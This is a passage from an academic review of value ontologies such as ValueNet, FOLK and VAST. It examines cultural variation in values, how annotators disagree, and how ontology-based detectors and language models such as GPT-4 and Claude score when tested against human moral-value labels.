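Some psychologists start from a language's vocabulary instead of a theory. De Raad, Morales-Vives and colleagues, in *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle*, compared lists of 641 Dutch, 496 Austrian German and 566 Spanish values, with about 450 to 630 participants for each, and looked for a structure common to all three. Schwartz's comment on their work, *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), largely dismisses the problems they saw in the theory-driven approach and points to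 links between their findings and the theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) replied in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, discussing how well each approach covers the domain. The vocabulary approach is also limited in whose values it covers, since all three languages are European.

The best defence of Schwartz's theory is the amount of data behind it. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries. Individuals differ substantially in how they rank the values, but most societies have similar average rankings. ValueNet's relation for cross-cultural priorities could store this shared ranking. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) also consider Schwartz's theory robust across cultures and call the evidence for Moral Foundations Theory "more mixed".

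### The same value in different places

Moral Foundations Theory has a different defence, which De Giorgis and Gangemi put in terms of logic. A concept's intension is its definition, and its extension is the set of things that fall under it. On this account, the intension of each moral pair is universal, but its extension varies by culture. Every culture has a notion of degradation, but what people regard as degrading depends on where and when they live.

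Schwartz's values seem to vary in a similar way. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked whether countries differ more in which behaviours people see as examples of a value than in how important people consider the value. Their first study, with 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, found several meaningful differences in these behaviours. Scharfbillig and colleagues give an example from this line of research, in which people in Brazil associate protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the UK associate it with recycling.

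This supports the ontology but makes the triggers look worse. ValueNet's axioms describe a value's intension, and its triggers list its extension. If the extension varies by culture, the list needs to be labelled with the culture it describes. ValueNet's builders collected many of the triggers through WordNet, FrameNet and VerbNet, which describe English. If a graph listed recycling but not saving water as a trigger for concern for nature, a system using it would detect that value in a British leaflet about recycling but miss it in a Brazilian one about saving water. An editor could fix this by labelling each trigger with a place, but would need evidence from each place.

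### Values from seven websites

The folk values module, FOLK, is partly a response to the complaint about fixed lists. De Giorgis and Gangemi point out that people can say what they look for in a good friend without knowing any theory of values. They also mention harder questions, such as whether a healthy lifestyle should move someone up the waiting list for an organ transplant and whether being rich is a value. They note that answers vary widely.

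They took their 300 or so values mainly from lists of "cultural", "inner", "personal" or "core" values at seven web addresses. They arranged the values in a hierarchy and linked them, where possible, to Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. They say the main theories completely ignore intelligence, which has subclasses such as brilliance in their hierarchy. They also recorded the page each value came from, using PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data originated.

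De Giorgis and Gangemi call this approach bottom-up, but they didn't ask anyone what they value. A web address identifies a list's publisher, who may have had no reason to check how many people share the values on it. One example of such a list is a worksheet from Brené Brown, LLC (2020), the company of an American author on leadership, although it may not be among the seven sources. The worksheet may be a good exercise, but its list is not a survey of what people value. It includes wealth, thrift, sportsmanship and risk-taking along with loyalty and tradition. Readers get 60 seconds to choose the five values they connect with most strongly, and they can add their own.

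Even counting how many of the seven lists include a value would be misleading, because websites copy one another. Two of the lists include risk, apparently with the same definition about following your gut, which sounds more like advice to entrepreneurs than folk wisdom. De Giorgis and Gangemi's detector found folk values in most of the Reddit comments they tried, but detecting a value in a comment doesn't show that the writer holds it.

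FOLK therefore covers more of everyday life than Schwartz's list does, but the evidence about whose lives it covers is much weaker. The record of sources helps a little, since a user who distrusts one website can find and exclude every value that came from it.

### The VAST graph

Ruskov and colleagues built their own graph for VAST, an EU-funded project on how European values have changed. The project covers Greek tragedies and modern theatre, seventeenth-century works of natural philosophy and today's science museums, and traditional fairy tales and their contemporary versions. The graph has four domains:

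- **Artifacts** include plays, pictures, questionnaires and recordings. A segment, such as a few lines of a play, can have its own entry.
- **Users** are either experts or members of the public. Their profiles can include age, gender, education, nationality and mother tongue.
- **Activities** are occasions such as a school lesson or a theatre visit. The graph stores the date, the place, the steps and any supporting material, because a worksheet can influence what people see in a play.
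- **Concepts** include Schwartz's values. This domain also contains terms, which are the labels that people attach to segments.

In VAST, concepts and terms have no date or place, but the relations between them do. Ruskov and colleagues use three main relations: "has broader term", "shows features of" and "is in conflict with". The first two have equivalents in CIDOC CRM, a standard model for museum data, but the third does not. VAST records a conflict between two values as something a particular person saw on a particular occasion, whereas an axiom in ValueNet opposes conservation to openness to change for everyone at all times.

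#### Two readers of *Antigone*

In Sophocles' play, Antigone buries her brother although Creon, the king, has forbidden it, and Creon condemns her to death. Suppose that two students annotate the lines in which she admits what she did. A student in Athens chooses the term "freedom" and adds that freedom is in conflict with the rule of law. A student in Milan chooses "rule of law", because Antigone appeals to a law higher than the king's. Both terms are official values of the European Union, which were the starting point for VAST's vocabulary. With simplified names, the graph might contain these facts:

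```
segment_1   partOf     Antigone

reading_1   about      segment_1
reading_1   by         student_1
reading_1   during     lesson_athens
reading_1   term       Freedom

reading_2   about      segment_1
reading_2   by         student_2
reading_2   during     lesson_milan
reading_2   term       RuleOfLaw

claim_1     by         student_1
claim_1     during     lesson_athens
claim_1     subject    Freedom
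claim_1     relation   isInConflictWith
claim_1     object     RuleOfLaw
```

Each reading has its own identifier, which links the reader, the occasion and the term, as a situation's identifier does in ValueNet. The claim about conflict has one too. Only the first student is committed to that claim, and the second may well think that freedom depends on the rule of law.

This query asks what people saw in the lines during the Athens lesson:

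```
SELECT ?term
WHERE { ?reading  :about   :segment_1 .
        ?reading  :term    ?term .
        ?reading  :during  :lesson_athens }
```

The query returns only Freedom, but it returns both terms if the last pattern is removed. A historian could use the same method to compare schoolchildren with classicists, or one decade with another.

#### Who still gets left out?

The VAST graph can hold many perspectives, but some enter it more easily than others. Experts choose the core vocabulary. Annotators work on English translations, so what they find in *Antigone* depends partly on the translator. When someone answers an open question in their own words, the program stores the answer as a fact only if it can match it to something already in the graph. It keeps other answers as artifacts for researchers to study later. If a Greek student answered "philotimo", a word for a sense of honour and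 duty with no exact English equivalent, the program would probably store it as an artifact.

Mind maps are more open because students can introduce new terms. But students usually don't label the lines they draw between terms, and Ruskov and colleagues record these unlabelled lines as "shows features of". If a student connected freedom and law because the two clash, the graph would record that one resembles the other.

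### How far do readers differ?

This extra structure would be unnecessary if readers nearly always agreed. Epstein and colleagues measured how much readers disagree. The researchers had 281 people in the United States install a browser extension that collected posts from their X feeds. Another 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6, which produced 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. The median number of raters per post was six. All raters had practised on posts with known answers and passed a short test, so they had at least a basic understanding of the values.

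For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared how two people had ranked the 19 values, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages:

| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
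| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The figure of 0.201 exaggerates the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each rate one value 1 and the rest 0, but choose different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on the other 17. If both rate every value 0, the correlation is undefined and Epstein and colleagues leave the pair out, even though the two agree perfectly.

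On average, one person's rating differed by 1.1 points from the average of the others. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points each, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4. That small gap may not mean that personal security is a clearer concept. Even the posts that Epstein and colleagues had selected for it received an average rating of only 0.6, so people mostly agreed that it was absent.

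Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The raters' comments also show that they paid attention to different things. One post was about an American football player who thanked a fourth-grade teacher. One rater wrote, "It is about his success," while another thought it was about gratitude to people who inspire us, which Epstein and colleagues link to caring and dependability.

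The personalised model combines the trained GPT-4o's ratings with a person's answers to 25 calibration questions, each about one value in one post. Adding those answers raised the correlation between the model's predictions and the same person's ratings of other posts from 0.294 to 0.334. This is further evidence that the disagreement is not pure noise, because noise would not help to predict a person's other ratings.

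The gain is modest, though, and the shared rating was usually the most important input to the personalised model. A graph with one label per item would therefore capture much of what can be predicted about a reader's ratings. It would do worst on values such as caring and humility, because people disagree widely about which items express them. These results come from American raters and posts on X, and readers from several countries might differ more.

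#### Do experts agree?

Even specialists disagree about which values a text expresses. Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to label 2,648 news articles and excerpts from party manifestos in nine languages. The annotators trained on flashcards, followed a shared guide and met regularly to discuss difficult cases. Their agreement was 0.546 for Schwartz's ten values and 0.486 for the 19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These scores cover only passages that two annotators both marked, so they leave out cases where one saw a value and the other saw none.

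Curators then settled the disagreements and produced a single set of labels. They followed written guidelines and earlier decisions, which made the labels comparable across languages. This is a sensible way to build training data, but unless the dataset also includes the original annotations, a label that settled a disagreement between two experts looks the same as one they both agreed on.

### What does it cost to store perspectives?

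Suppose that six people rate a post for humility. Three give it 0, two give it 5 and one gives it 6. There are several ways to put this into a graph:

| What the graph stores | Entry for humility | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 3, the rounded average | Nobody gave a 3, and the readers fell into two camps |
| A distribution | Three 0s, two 5s and one 6 | Who was in each camp, and whether they also split over other posts |
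| Separate readings | Six ratings, each with a reader and a date | Nothing about these six readers |

Storing each person's reading separately takes much more space. Epstein and colleagues' posts would need about 99,000 labels if each post had one label per value. Keeping every person's ratings makes about 615,000, and each needs several facts to record who gave it and when. Even these ratings cover less than 0.6% of the possible pairs of person and post, so a program will nearly always have to predict what a particular reader would see in a particular post.

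Recording which values someone sees in political posts, along with that person's age and nationality, also creates a privacy risk. Epstein and colleagues share their data only case by case for this reason.

The main benefit, as with statements in the VAE ontology, is that contradictory views can coexist. But the reasoner can do less with them. It can infer from the first student's reading that someone saw freedom in Antigone's confession, but not that the confession expresses freedom. Like the care robot, it needs a rule about whose view counts before it can use the reading as a fact about the play.

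If a value graph follows experts, someone must still decide between experts who disagree. Following the user's own interpretation suits a personal assistant, but Epstein and colleagues warn that ranking social media posts by users' values could create filter bubbles. The builders of a moral graph instead ask people which of two values is wiser in a given context.

Majority voting looks like the neutral choice, but it can bring back the contradictions that separate readings were supposed to prevent. Suppose that three readers answer three questions about *Antigone*, and that they all accept that a passage can't endorse two values if those values conflict in it:

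| | Does the passage endorse freedom? | Does it endorse the rule of law? | Do the two conflict in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reader B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reader C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each reader's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If an editor enters the majority's answers as facts, along with the principle that all three readers accept, a reasoner will report a contradiction. To avoid this, the editor could put only two of the questions to a vote and let the reasoner derive the third answer, but the result would then depend on which two the editor chose.

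## How are value ontologies tested, and how accurate are they?

A reasoner can find the contradiction in the majority's answers about *Antigone*, but it can't work out whether the passage really endorses freedom. Checking an ontology's logic is a different job from checking what it leads a program to conclude about a text. Builders use four kinds of test:

| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows |
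|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Runs a reasoner over the axioms and facts | The statements don't contradict one another |
| Competency questions | Writes a query for each question the ontology is meant to answer | The ontology can express the answers, and a program can retrieve them |
| Coverage | Counts the texts in which a detector finds at least one value | The graph has triggers for a lot of ordinary language |
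| Agreement with human labels | Compares the detected values with the values people marked in the same texts | The detector reads texts roughly as those people do |

Of these tests, a consistency check shows the least about accuracy. If an editor swapped the two sides of every moral pair in ValueNet, so that Harm became a value and Care a violation, a reasoner would find no contradiction, because the axioms only require each pair to have one value and one violation. The check is still worth running, since a single contradiction makes every answer unreliable, as in the patriotism example.

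An ontology that can answer a competency question may still answer it wrongly. One such question for FOLK, the folk values module, is what attitude a sentence expresses towards something in it. De Giorgis and Gangemi show how a query can answer this for a Reddit comment arguing that stealing Emmanuel Macron's data is worse than anything Macron may have done. The query returns the sensible result that the comment presents the thief as doing something reprehensible. But FRED's graph puts "dishonesty" in the role of the thief, which means that dishonesty stole the data.

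Only a comparison with people's judgments can reveal mistakes like this. The leave-one-out test of PageRank was such a comparison, but it used the judgments of people who compiled and mapped a dictionary rather than people reading a text.

### Coverage on Reddit

De Giorgis and Gangemi took their Reddit comments from the collection described in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022). At least three trained annotators labelled each comment for moral concerns. Besides the moral foundations, they could choose "non-moral" or "thin morality", which means a moral judgment that doesn't clearly refer to any foundation.

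FRED produced a graph for 944 entries, and the detector found at least one folk value in 855 of them, or 91%. This looks impressive until one separates the entries by what the annotators had said about them:

| Annotator's label | Entries | Entries with a detected folk value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral or thin morality | 716 | 635 | 89% |
| At least one moral foundation | 228 | 220 | 96% |

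Of all 944 entries, 24% had a foundation label, compared with 26% of those in which the detector found a folk value. A detection therefore hardly changes the odds that a person saw one of the foundations in the comment.

This comparison is a little unfair to the detector for two reasons. First, the 944 entries are individual annotators' readings of only 306 comments. If one annotator called a comment non-moral and another saw loyalty in it, the comment appears in both rows of the table, with the same detector output each time. Second, folk values include some, such as learning and intelligence, that a comment can express without being moral. De Giorgis and Gangemi say they had no labelled data for such values, and present the result as an increase in coverage, not as a measure of accuracy.

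However, coverage does not measure whether the detected values are correct, so a detector that found wisdom in every comment would have perfect coverage. Two annotators labelled the Macron comment thin morality and a third labelled it non-moral, while the detector found five values in it. Betrayal came from the verb "expose", which is reasonable for a comment about leaking someone's data, and Risk came from "dangerous". Learning came from "course", because FRED assigned the word the wrong sense, a course of study instead of the course of an election. The comment counts as a success in the coverage test, and would have even if Learning had been the only value found.

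### Agreement with labels on tweets

Asprino and colleagues ran the more demanding test. They compared ValueNet's detector with human labels on 6,075 tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, some 35,000 tweets that Joe Hoover and colleagues released in 2020. The labels are the value and the violation from each of the five original moral pairs, plus "non-moral". Asprino and colleagues counted a label if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it. For instance, two of four annotators labeled "I have no respect for the home run king" as subversion and the other two labeled it non-moral, so the tweet received both labels.

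The comparison system was a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model received a tweet and estimated how strongly each label followed from it, without any training on labelled tweets. Another version added a sentence about the tweet's emotion, such as "This sentence is about joy sentiment." The best version accepted every label that either of the two had produced.

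They scored each method with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the method finds:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

ValueNet's detector found 70% of the tweets labelled as harm, and 39% of its detections of harm were right, which gives an F1 score of .50. These are the scores for all the labels:

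| Label | ValueNet's detector | Best inference method | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .39 | .41 | .11 |
| Harm | .50 | .43 | .17 |
| Fairness | .13 | .53 | .09 |
| Cheating | .41 | .38 | .15 |
| Loyalty | .34 | .43 | .10 |
| Betrayal | .27 | .25 | .07 |
| Authority | .11 | .22 | .05 |
| Subversion | .21 | .24 | .11 |
| Purity | .19 | .12 | .05 |
| Degradation | .18 | .20 | .06 |
| Non-moral | .65 | .62 | .53 |
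| **Weighted average of all labels** | .44 | .45 | .27 |
| **Plain mean of the ten moral labels** | .27 | .32 | .10 |

Asprino and colleagues report a weighted average, in which each label counts in proportion to the number of tweets that have it. The two methods score almost the same by this measure, and well above chance. But "non-moral" makes up nearly two fifths of all the labels and is by far the easiest to get right, so it raises the average a lot. The mean over the ten moral labels alone is .27 for the detector and .32 for the inference method.

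Even the F1 scores for "non-moral", .65 for the detector and .62 for the inference method, are barely higher than what a program would get by calling every tweet non-moral. Random guesses of "non-moral" were right 44% of the time, so about 44% of the tweets had that label. The program would therefore have a precision of .44 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of .61.

Non-moral tweets also account for nearly all of the apparent benefit of adding emotions. The inference method's weighted score rose from .35 without emotions to .45 in the combined version, but its mean over the ten moral labels was .32 in both.

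#### Where the detector goes wrong

The detector's scores for fairness and authority are close to chance. Only 16% of the tweets it labelled as fairness were right, and it missed 89% of the tweets that annotators had labelled that way. Yet it did better than the inference method on cheating, where 75% of its labels were right. It seems to recognise complaints about injustice much better than appeals to justice.

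Asprino and colleagues suggest that broad concepts such as harm are easier to detect than opaque ones such as purity. This can't explain the result for fairness, because the inference method scored .53 on the same tweets. A more likely cause is that ValueNet has the wrong triggers for fairness or that FRED doesn't link the tweets' words to the right ones.

One of the detector's errors came from a bad trigger. A tweet condemned anti-Islam bigotry after the Paris attacks and pointed out that ISIS kills more Muslims than anyone else. Annotators labelled it as cheating and harm. The detector found both, with triggers such as the word sense for murder and the DBpedia entry for bigotry, but it also found purity, because the graph lists the DBpedia entry for Muslims as a trigger for purity. The link between religion and purity comes from Moral Foundations Theory, but a tweet that mentions Muslims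 need not be about anything sacred. An editor could remove this trigger, but the detector would then miss some tweets that are about religious purity.

### Do language models do better?

The inference method was reasonably competitive in 2022. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, still found a method of this kind competitive with Davinci, a version of GPT-3. Larger models later outperformed it. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, tested six of them on Reddit comments about everyday life and American politics, without training them on the task.

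Bulla and colleagues tested two ways of prompting the models. The first used a single prompt to ask whether a comment was moral and, if so, which foundations it involved. The second used separate prompts for the two questions, and asked about foundations only if the model had judged the comment moral. The middle columns show weighted F1 scores for five foundations, each combining a value with its violation. They leave out "non-moral" because Bulla and colleagues recognised that including it would overstate the models' performance.

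| Method | One prompt | Two prompts | Against the other annotators (best prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | .24 | .16 | .27 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | .30 | .29 | .38 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | .24 | .43 | .54 |
| Mixtral | .43 | .41 | .54 |
| Llama-3 (70 billion) | .44 | .45 | .57 |
| GPT-3.5 | .50 | .48 | .63 |
| GPT-4 | .50 | .55 | .66 |
| One human annotator | | | .59 |

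Every large language model beat the inference method when using its better prompt. GPT-4's highest score was .69, on care, and its lowest was .30, on authority. All of these models are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), so the table probably understates what a current model could do.

The last column shows how well a person would do, which can't be judged from an F1 score alone. Bulla and colleagues removed one annotator, took the majority vote of the others as the correct answer, and scored both the removed annotator and the models against it. They repeated this for each of the six annotators of the comments about everyday life. People scored .59 on average, below GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If every annotator counts equally, regardless of how many comments they labelled, the gap is smaller, with people at .57 and both models at .60.

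Bulla and colleagues explain that the correct answer in this test of recognising human values is only the majority's view, which GPT-4 predicts better than a typical individual does. The best annotators still scored slightly higher, at .71 against GPT-4's .69.

On authority, people scored only .21 against their colleagues, so no detector could be expected to do very well. But people reached .53 on fairness, so disagreement among readers doesn't adequately explain ValueNet's score of .13.

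#### An indirect comparison

Bulla and colleagues didn't run ValueNet's detector, although De Giorgis and Gangemi were among them. Any comparison between the detector and these language models is therefore indirect. The inference method links the two studies, because it was about level with the detector on Twitter and far behind GPT-4 on Reddit. This makes it likely that GPT-4 would beat the detector too, but the link is loose:

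- The texts were different, and so were the versions of the inference method.
- The detector had to distinguish loyalty from betrayal, while the language models only had to recognise that a comment was about one or the other.
- The Reddit test was easier in another way. Bulla and colleagues left out the comments on French politics because annotators agreed so little about them, along with items that had only one annotator or that annotators were unsure about. About a third of the corpus remained.

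A study that gave both methods the same texts and labels would settle the matter. It should use several collections of texts, because a method's score can depend heavily on where the texts come from. Trager and colleagues trained BERT, a smaller language model, on tweets and found that it scored .75 for care on tweets but .43 on Reddit comments. ValueNet's detector needs no labelled examples, so its score might drop less when the texts change.

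### How much do annotators agree?

All these scores depend on labels about which people disagreed. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report these levels of agreement, on a scale where 1 means that annotators always agree and 0 that they agree half the time:

| Label | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .67 |
| Fairness | .63 | .64 |
| Loyalty | .62 | .82 |
| Authority | .52 | .78 |
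| Purity | .58 | .83 |
| Any moral content | .34 | .38 |

In the table, annotators of the Reddit comments agreed about purity more than about anything else, although people and models both find it one of the hardest values to detect. Agreement is high because purity is rare. A majority of annotators marked it in only 323 of the 16,123 comments, and agreement that a value is absent counts as much in the measure as agreement that it is present.

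Suppose that two annotators read 100 comments. Each marks purity in four of them, but they overlap on only one:

```
both mark purity          1
only one marks it         6
neither marks it         93

observed agreement   = (1 + 93) / 100               = .94
score in the table   = 2 × .94 − 1                  = .88
agreement by chance  = .04 × .04 + .96 × .96        = .923
kappa                = (.94 − .923) / (1 − .923)    = .22
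```

Kappa is a stricter measure because it subtracts the agreement two people would reach by marking comments at random at the same rates. Here kappa is .22, while the score in the table would be .88. The annotators agreed on one of the seven comments in which anyone saw purity. Trager and colleagues report both measures for Reddit, and most of their kappas are low.

Both measures can mislead when a value is rare. Kappa can be very low even when annotators are careful, while the adjusted score can be very high just because they agree that most comments aren't about purity. For judging a detector, the most important agreement is on cases where at least one annotator saw the value, because those are the cases the detector is supposed to find.

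This problem affects the row for any moral content much less, since moral comments are fairly common. The .38 for Reddit in that row means that two annotators agreed about seven times in ten on whether a comment had any moral content. Annotators also differed widely in confidence. In the part of the corpus that De Giorgis and Gangemi used, one annotator was not confident about 94 of 157 entries, while another was unsure about 6 of 302.

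Training annotators more wouldn't necessarily help. The Reddit annotators were undergraduates who had trained for two months, and Trager and colleagues chose the best five of 27 to do most of the work. The annotators were told to be consistent but not to ignore their own beliefs, because pressure to agree can produce false agreement. They were more liberal than the average American and from wealthier families. A detector that matched their majority perfectly would reproduce how a small and rather unusual group reads Reddit.

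### What should count as the right answer?

Researchers use several rules to turn disagreements between annotators into a gold standard, the set of answers against which they score a detector. If one of three annotators sees loyalty in a comment, majority voting, which Asprino and colleagues and Bulla and colleagues used, marks loyalty as absent, and a detector that finds it is scored as wrong. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counts a label if at least one annotator gave it, so the same detector would be scored as right.

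Skorski and Landowska use a third rule, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and weighs their answers accordingly. Suppose that a tenth of all comments express loyalty, and that each annotator notices it in half of those comments and wrongly marks it in 5% of the others. For the comment that only one annotator marked, the calculation is

```
present:  .10 × .50 × .50 × .50  =  .0125
absent:   .90 × .05 × .95 × .95  =  .0406

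probability of loyalty = .0125 / (.0125 + .0406) = .24
```

If the annotator who marked it were more careful and wrongly marked only 1% of comments, the probability would rise to .61. One careful annotator can therefore outweigh two who left the comment unmarked. This makes sense if people often overlook values, and Skorski and Landowska estimate that annotators miss about half of the true cases.

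#### The same model under two rules

The rule for combining annotators' labels can reverse a study's conclusion. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), counted a value as present if any annotator had marked it. It compared Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, and some other language models with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the labels. Averaged over the five foundations, DeBERTa scored an F1 of .58 on Reddit and .74 on Twitter, while Claude scored .46 and .53. The paper concluded that language models systematically overlook moral content.

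With the weighted rule, they reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Claude and two other large models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators, and they missed far fewer cases than people did. These are the shares of true cases that Claude missed on Reddit under each rule:

| Foundation | If any annotator's mark counts | If the rule weighs annotators by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% |
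| Fairness | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% |
| Purity | 70% | 8% |

The prompts may account for some of the difference, but better prompts raised F1 scores by at most .08 in the earlier study. Most of the difference must come from how a true case is defined. If one annotator's mark is enough to make a case true, a model is penalized for missing even stray or idiosyncratic labels. DeBERTa could learn how inclusive the rule was from its training labels, while Claude had to infer it without that training.

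The weighted rule also has problems. It assumes that each comment has one true answer and that annotators who disagree with it are mistaken, so it treats someone with an unusual moral outlook as unreliable. Skorski and Landowska also included each language model as an additional annotator when they estimated the true answers, so the model's own labels influenced the answers they scored it against. With only three or four people per comment, one extra vote could matter a lot.

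In an attempt to check the result independently, an expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the models in most cases, but one example is less convincing. A commenter scolds someone for not reporting a stolen cat to the police, and no annotator saw anything moral in it. Claude found care and fairness, which seems right. It also found authority because the comment appeals to the police, which is much like finding purity in a tweet because it mentions Muslims.

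#### Scoring each reader separately

Another option is to measure how well a program predicts each person's answer, rather than a single answer for everyone. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) did this in *Learning Moral Diversity* for the 23 annotators of the Twitter corpus. They added a layer to BERT that adjusts its output for each annotator and compared the result with ordinary BERT, which gives everyone the same answer.

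The average F1 score rose from .63 to .73. Both figures are inflated because they include the many easy cases where a foundation is absent, just as an easy category inflated the results of ValueNet's detector on tweets. Over the ten moral labels alone, the mean rose from .47 to .62. The gains were largest for authority and purity, on which annotators agree less. Some of the disagreement was predictable, as it was with Epstein and colleagues' personalised model.

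When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label per tweet, the new model did worse than ordinary BERT. They attribute this partly to gaps in the data, since the average includes predictions for annotators who had never seen similar tweets. But a model that predicts individuals well may not be the best at predicting their majority.

ValueNet's detector gives the same answer for every annotator, which limits its score when it is tested against individual annotators' labels. If two of three annotators see loyalty in a tweet and one doesn't, the detector can match at most two of them. A fair test would compare the detector with the best possible single answer for each text, as well as with models that are given the annotator's identity. It would also report results for the moral labels separately from those for "non-moral", and include a human score for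 the same texts.

Even then, a detector could find the right value for the wrong reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) addresses this in a study of ethical judgments. It treats the majority's label as a "pragmatic comparison point", not as the moral truth. Annotators and language models chose the principles behind their judgments from the same list, so the study could compare their reasons as well as their verdicts.

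ValueNet is well suited to a similar test because its detector records what triggered each value. Annotators could mark the words that made them see a value, and a program could check whether the detector's triggers came from the same words. For the Macron comment, the detector would probably pass on Betrayal, which it drew from "expose", but not on Learning, which it drew from the course of an election.

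## Does a value ontology improve a learned model's reading of text?

ValueNet's detector finds values in text without learning from labelled examples, and language models find them without an ontology. A program can combine the two by passing the ontology's output to a learned model. A fair test compares the same model with and without the ontology. It also needs to show that any gain comes from the ontology's account of values, because extra text or extra training can raise a score.

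### How sandra turns roles into geometry

Lazzari and colleagues rely on a reasoner called sandra to compute how far a sentence satisfies each value's description. The method in *Sandra* gives every role its own axis in a space with many dimensions. A sentence becomes a point in this space, found by adding up the roles that its fragments fill. Each description marks out the part of the space that one can reach by combining its roles. Sandra works out how much of each of those roles it needs to get as close as possible to the sentence's point, then computes

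```
score = roles needed in a positive amount / all roles in the description
```

When no role is a special case of another, this is just the share of the description's roles that the sentence fills. Take two toy descriptions that share three of their four roles:

```
Care = { Agent, Action, Time, Beneficiary }
Harm = { Agent, Action, Time, Victim }
```

| Sentence | Roles it fills | Care | Harm |
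|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse sat with the patient all night | Agent, Action, Time, Beneficiary | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = .75 |
| The guard hit the prisoner | Agent, Action, Victim | 2/4 = .50 | 3/4 = .75 |
| The committee met on Tuesday | Agent, Action, Time | 3/4 = .75 | 3/4 = .75 |

The method ranks the first two sentences in the right order. But it scores the committee meeting as high for harm as the beating, because it counts the meeting's time and the beating's victim equally. Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't label a sentence "non-moral", since nearly every sentence fills general roles such as Agent.

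ValueNet's real descriptions have 51 roles on average, so an informative role such as Victim adds only about .02 to a value's score. A general role such as Agent adds .05 to the score of a value with 20 roles but only .01 to that of a value with 100, so a value with a short description can rank first even if the text fills only its general roles.

Some roles are special cases of others. If Perpetrator is a kind of Agent, its point has a 1 on both axes, and a sentence with a perpetrator therefore also fills the role Agent, as it should. The printed formula has an unwanted effect in the other direction. Suppose that a description includes Perpetrator but not Agent, and that a sentence has only an ordinary agent:

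```
axes:                       (Agent, Perpetrator)
sentence                  = (1, 0)
Perpetrator               = (1, 1)
closest multiple          = 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)
```

Because the amount, 0.5, is positive, the formula counts the role as filled and the committee as a perpetrator. Adding Agent to the description would fix this, because sandra could then reach the sentence's point exactly without using Perpetrator.

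Counting roles geometrically allows sandra to work inside a neural network. The network learns to place an image or a sentence in the space, and a smoother version of the count lets it learn from its errors. In the first tests, which used images, adding sandra raised a network's accuracy from 27% to 46% on one of seven types of visual puzzle. On the other six, accuracy stayed within a few points of the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight answers, with or without sandra.

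### Adding the scores to a text classifier

Lazzari and colleagues then tried sandra on the sentences Mistral-7B had written for them from examples of each value. They asked for 10,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of ten values (ValueNet's twelve without betrayal and liberty), and each request also listed 2 to 15 random roles to use. They threw out 1,166 sentences in which the model had invented roles, and lost others because their program couldn't read the model's output. They trained several standard classifiers on two thirds of the remaining 6,844 sentences and tested them on the rest.

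Each classifier received sandra's ten scores for each sentence, the sentence's word counts, or both. The word counts gave more weight to words found in few sentences. These are the accuracies of some of the classifiers. Guessing would score about .10.

| Classifier | Sandra's scores | Word counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (many small decision trees) | .50 | .45 | .62 |
| Random forest | .48 | .44 | .57 |
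| Logistic regression | .38 | .49 | .53 |
| Neural network | .49 | .45 | .47 |
| Naive Bayes | .29 | .43 | .42 |

The best result is .49 with word counts alone and .62 with word counts and the scores together, but these come from different classifiers. For LightGBM, adding the scores to word counts gave a larger gain, from .45 to .62. When Lazzari and colleagues used embeddings of whole sentences instead of word counts, adding the scores raised LightGBM's result from .42 to .57. Naive Bayes, however, did slightly worse with the scores than without them.

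On the face of it, this is good evidence for the ontology. There are three problems with it.

First, the classifiers' right answer for each sentence was the value in Mistral's examples, not a person's judgement. Lazzari and colleagues found some indirect support for these labels in the sentences' emotional tone, which was more positive on average for fairness and loyalty than for oppression and cheating. But a classifier can also do well by recognising traces of the examples. The name "John", which has nothing to do with morality, was among the most useful words for several values.

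Second, an accuracy of .50 doesn't show that the descriptions fit their values, since the intended value's description ranked first for only 30% of the sentences. The classifiers do better because they can learn any regular pattern in the ten scores, such as that a high score for Subversion often goes with Care. A classifier would be just as accurate if someone randomly swapped the names of the ten descriptions before training, so that the score for Harm appeared in the column for Loyalty.

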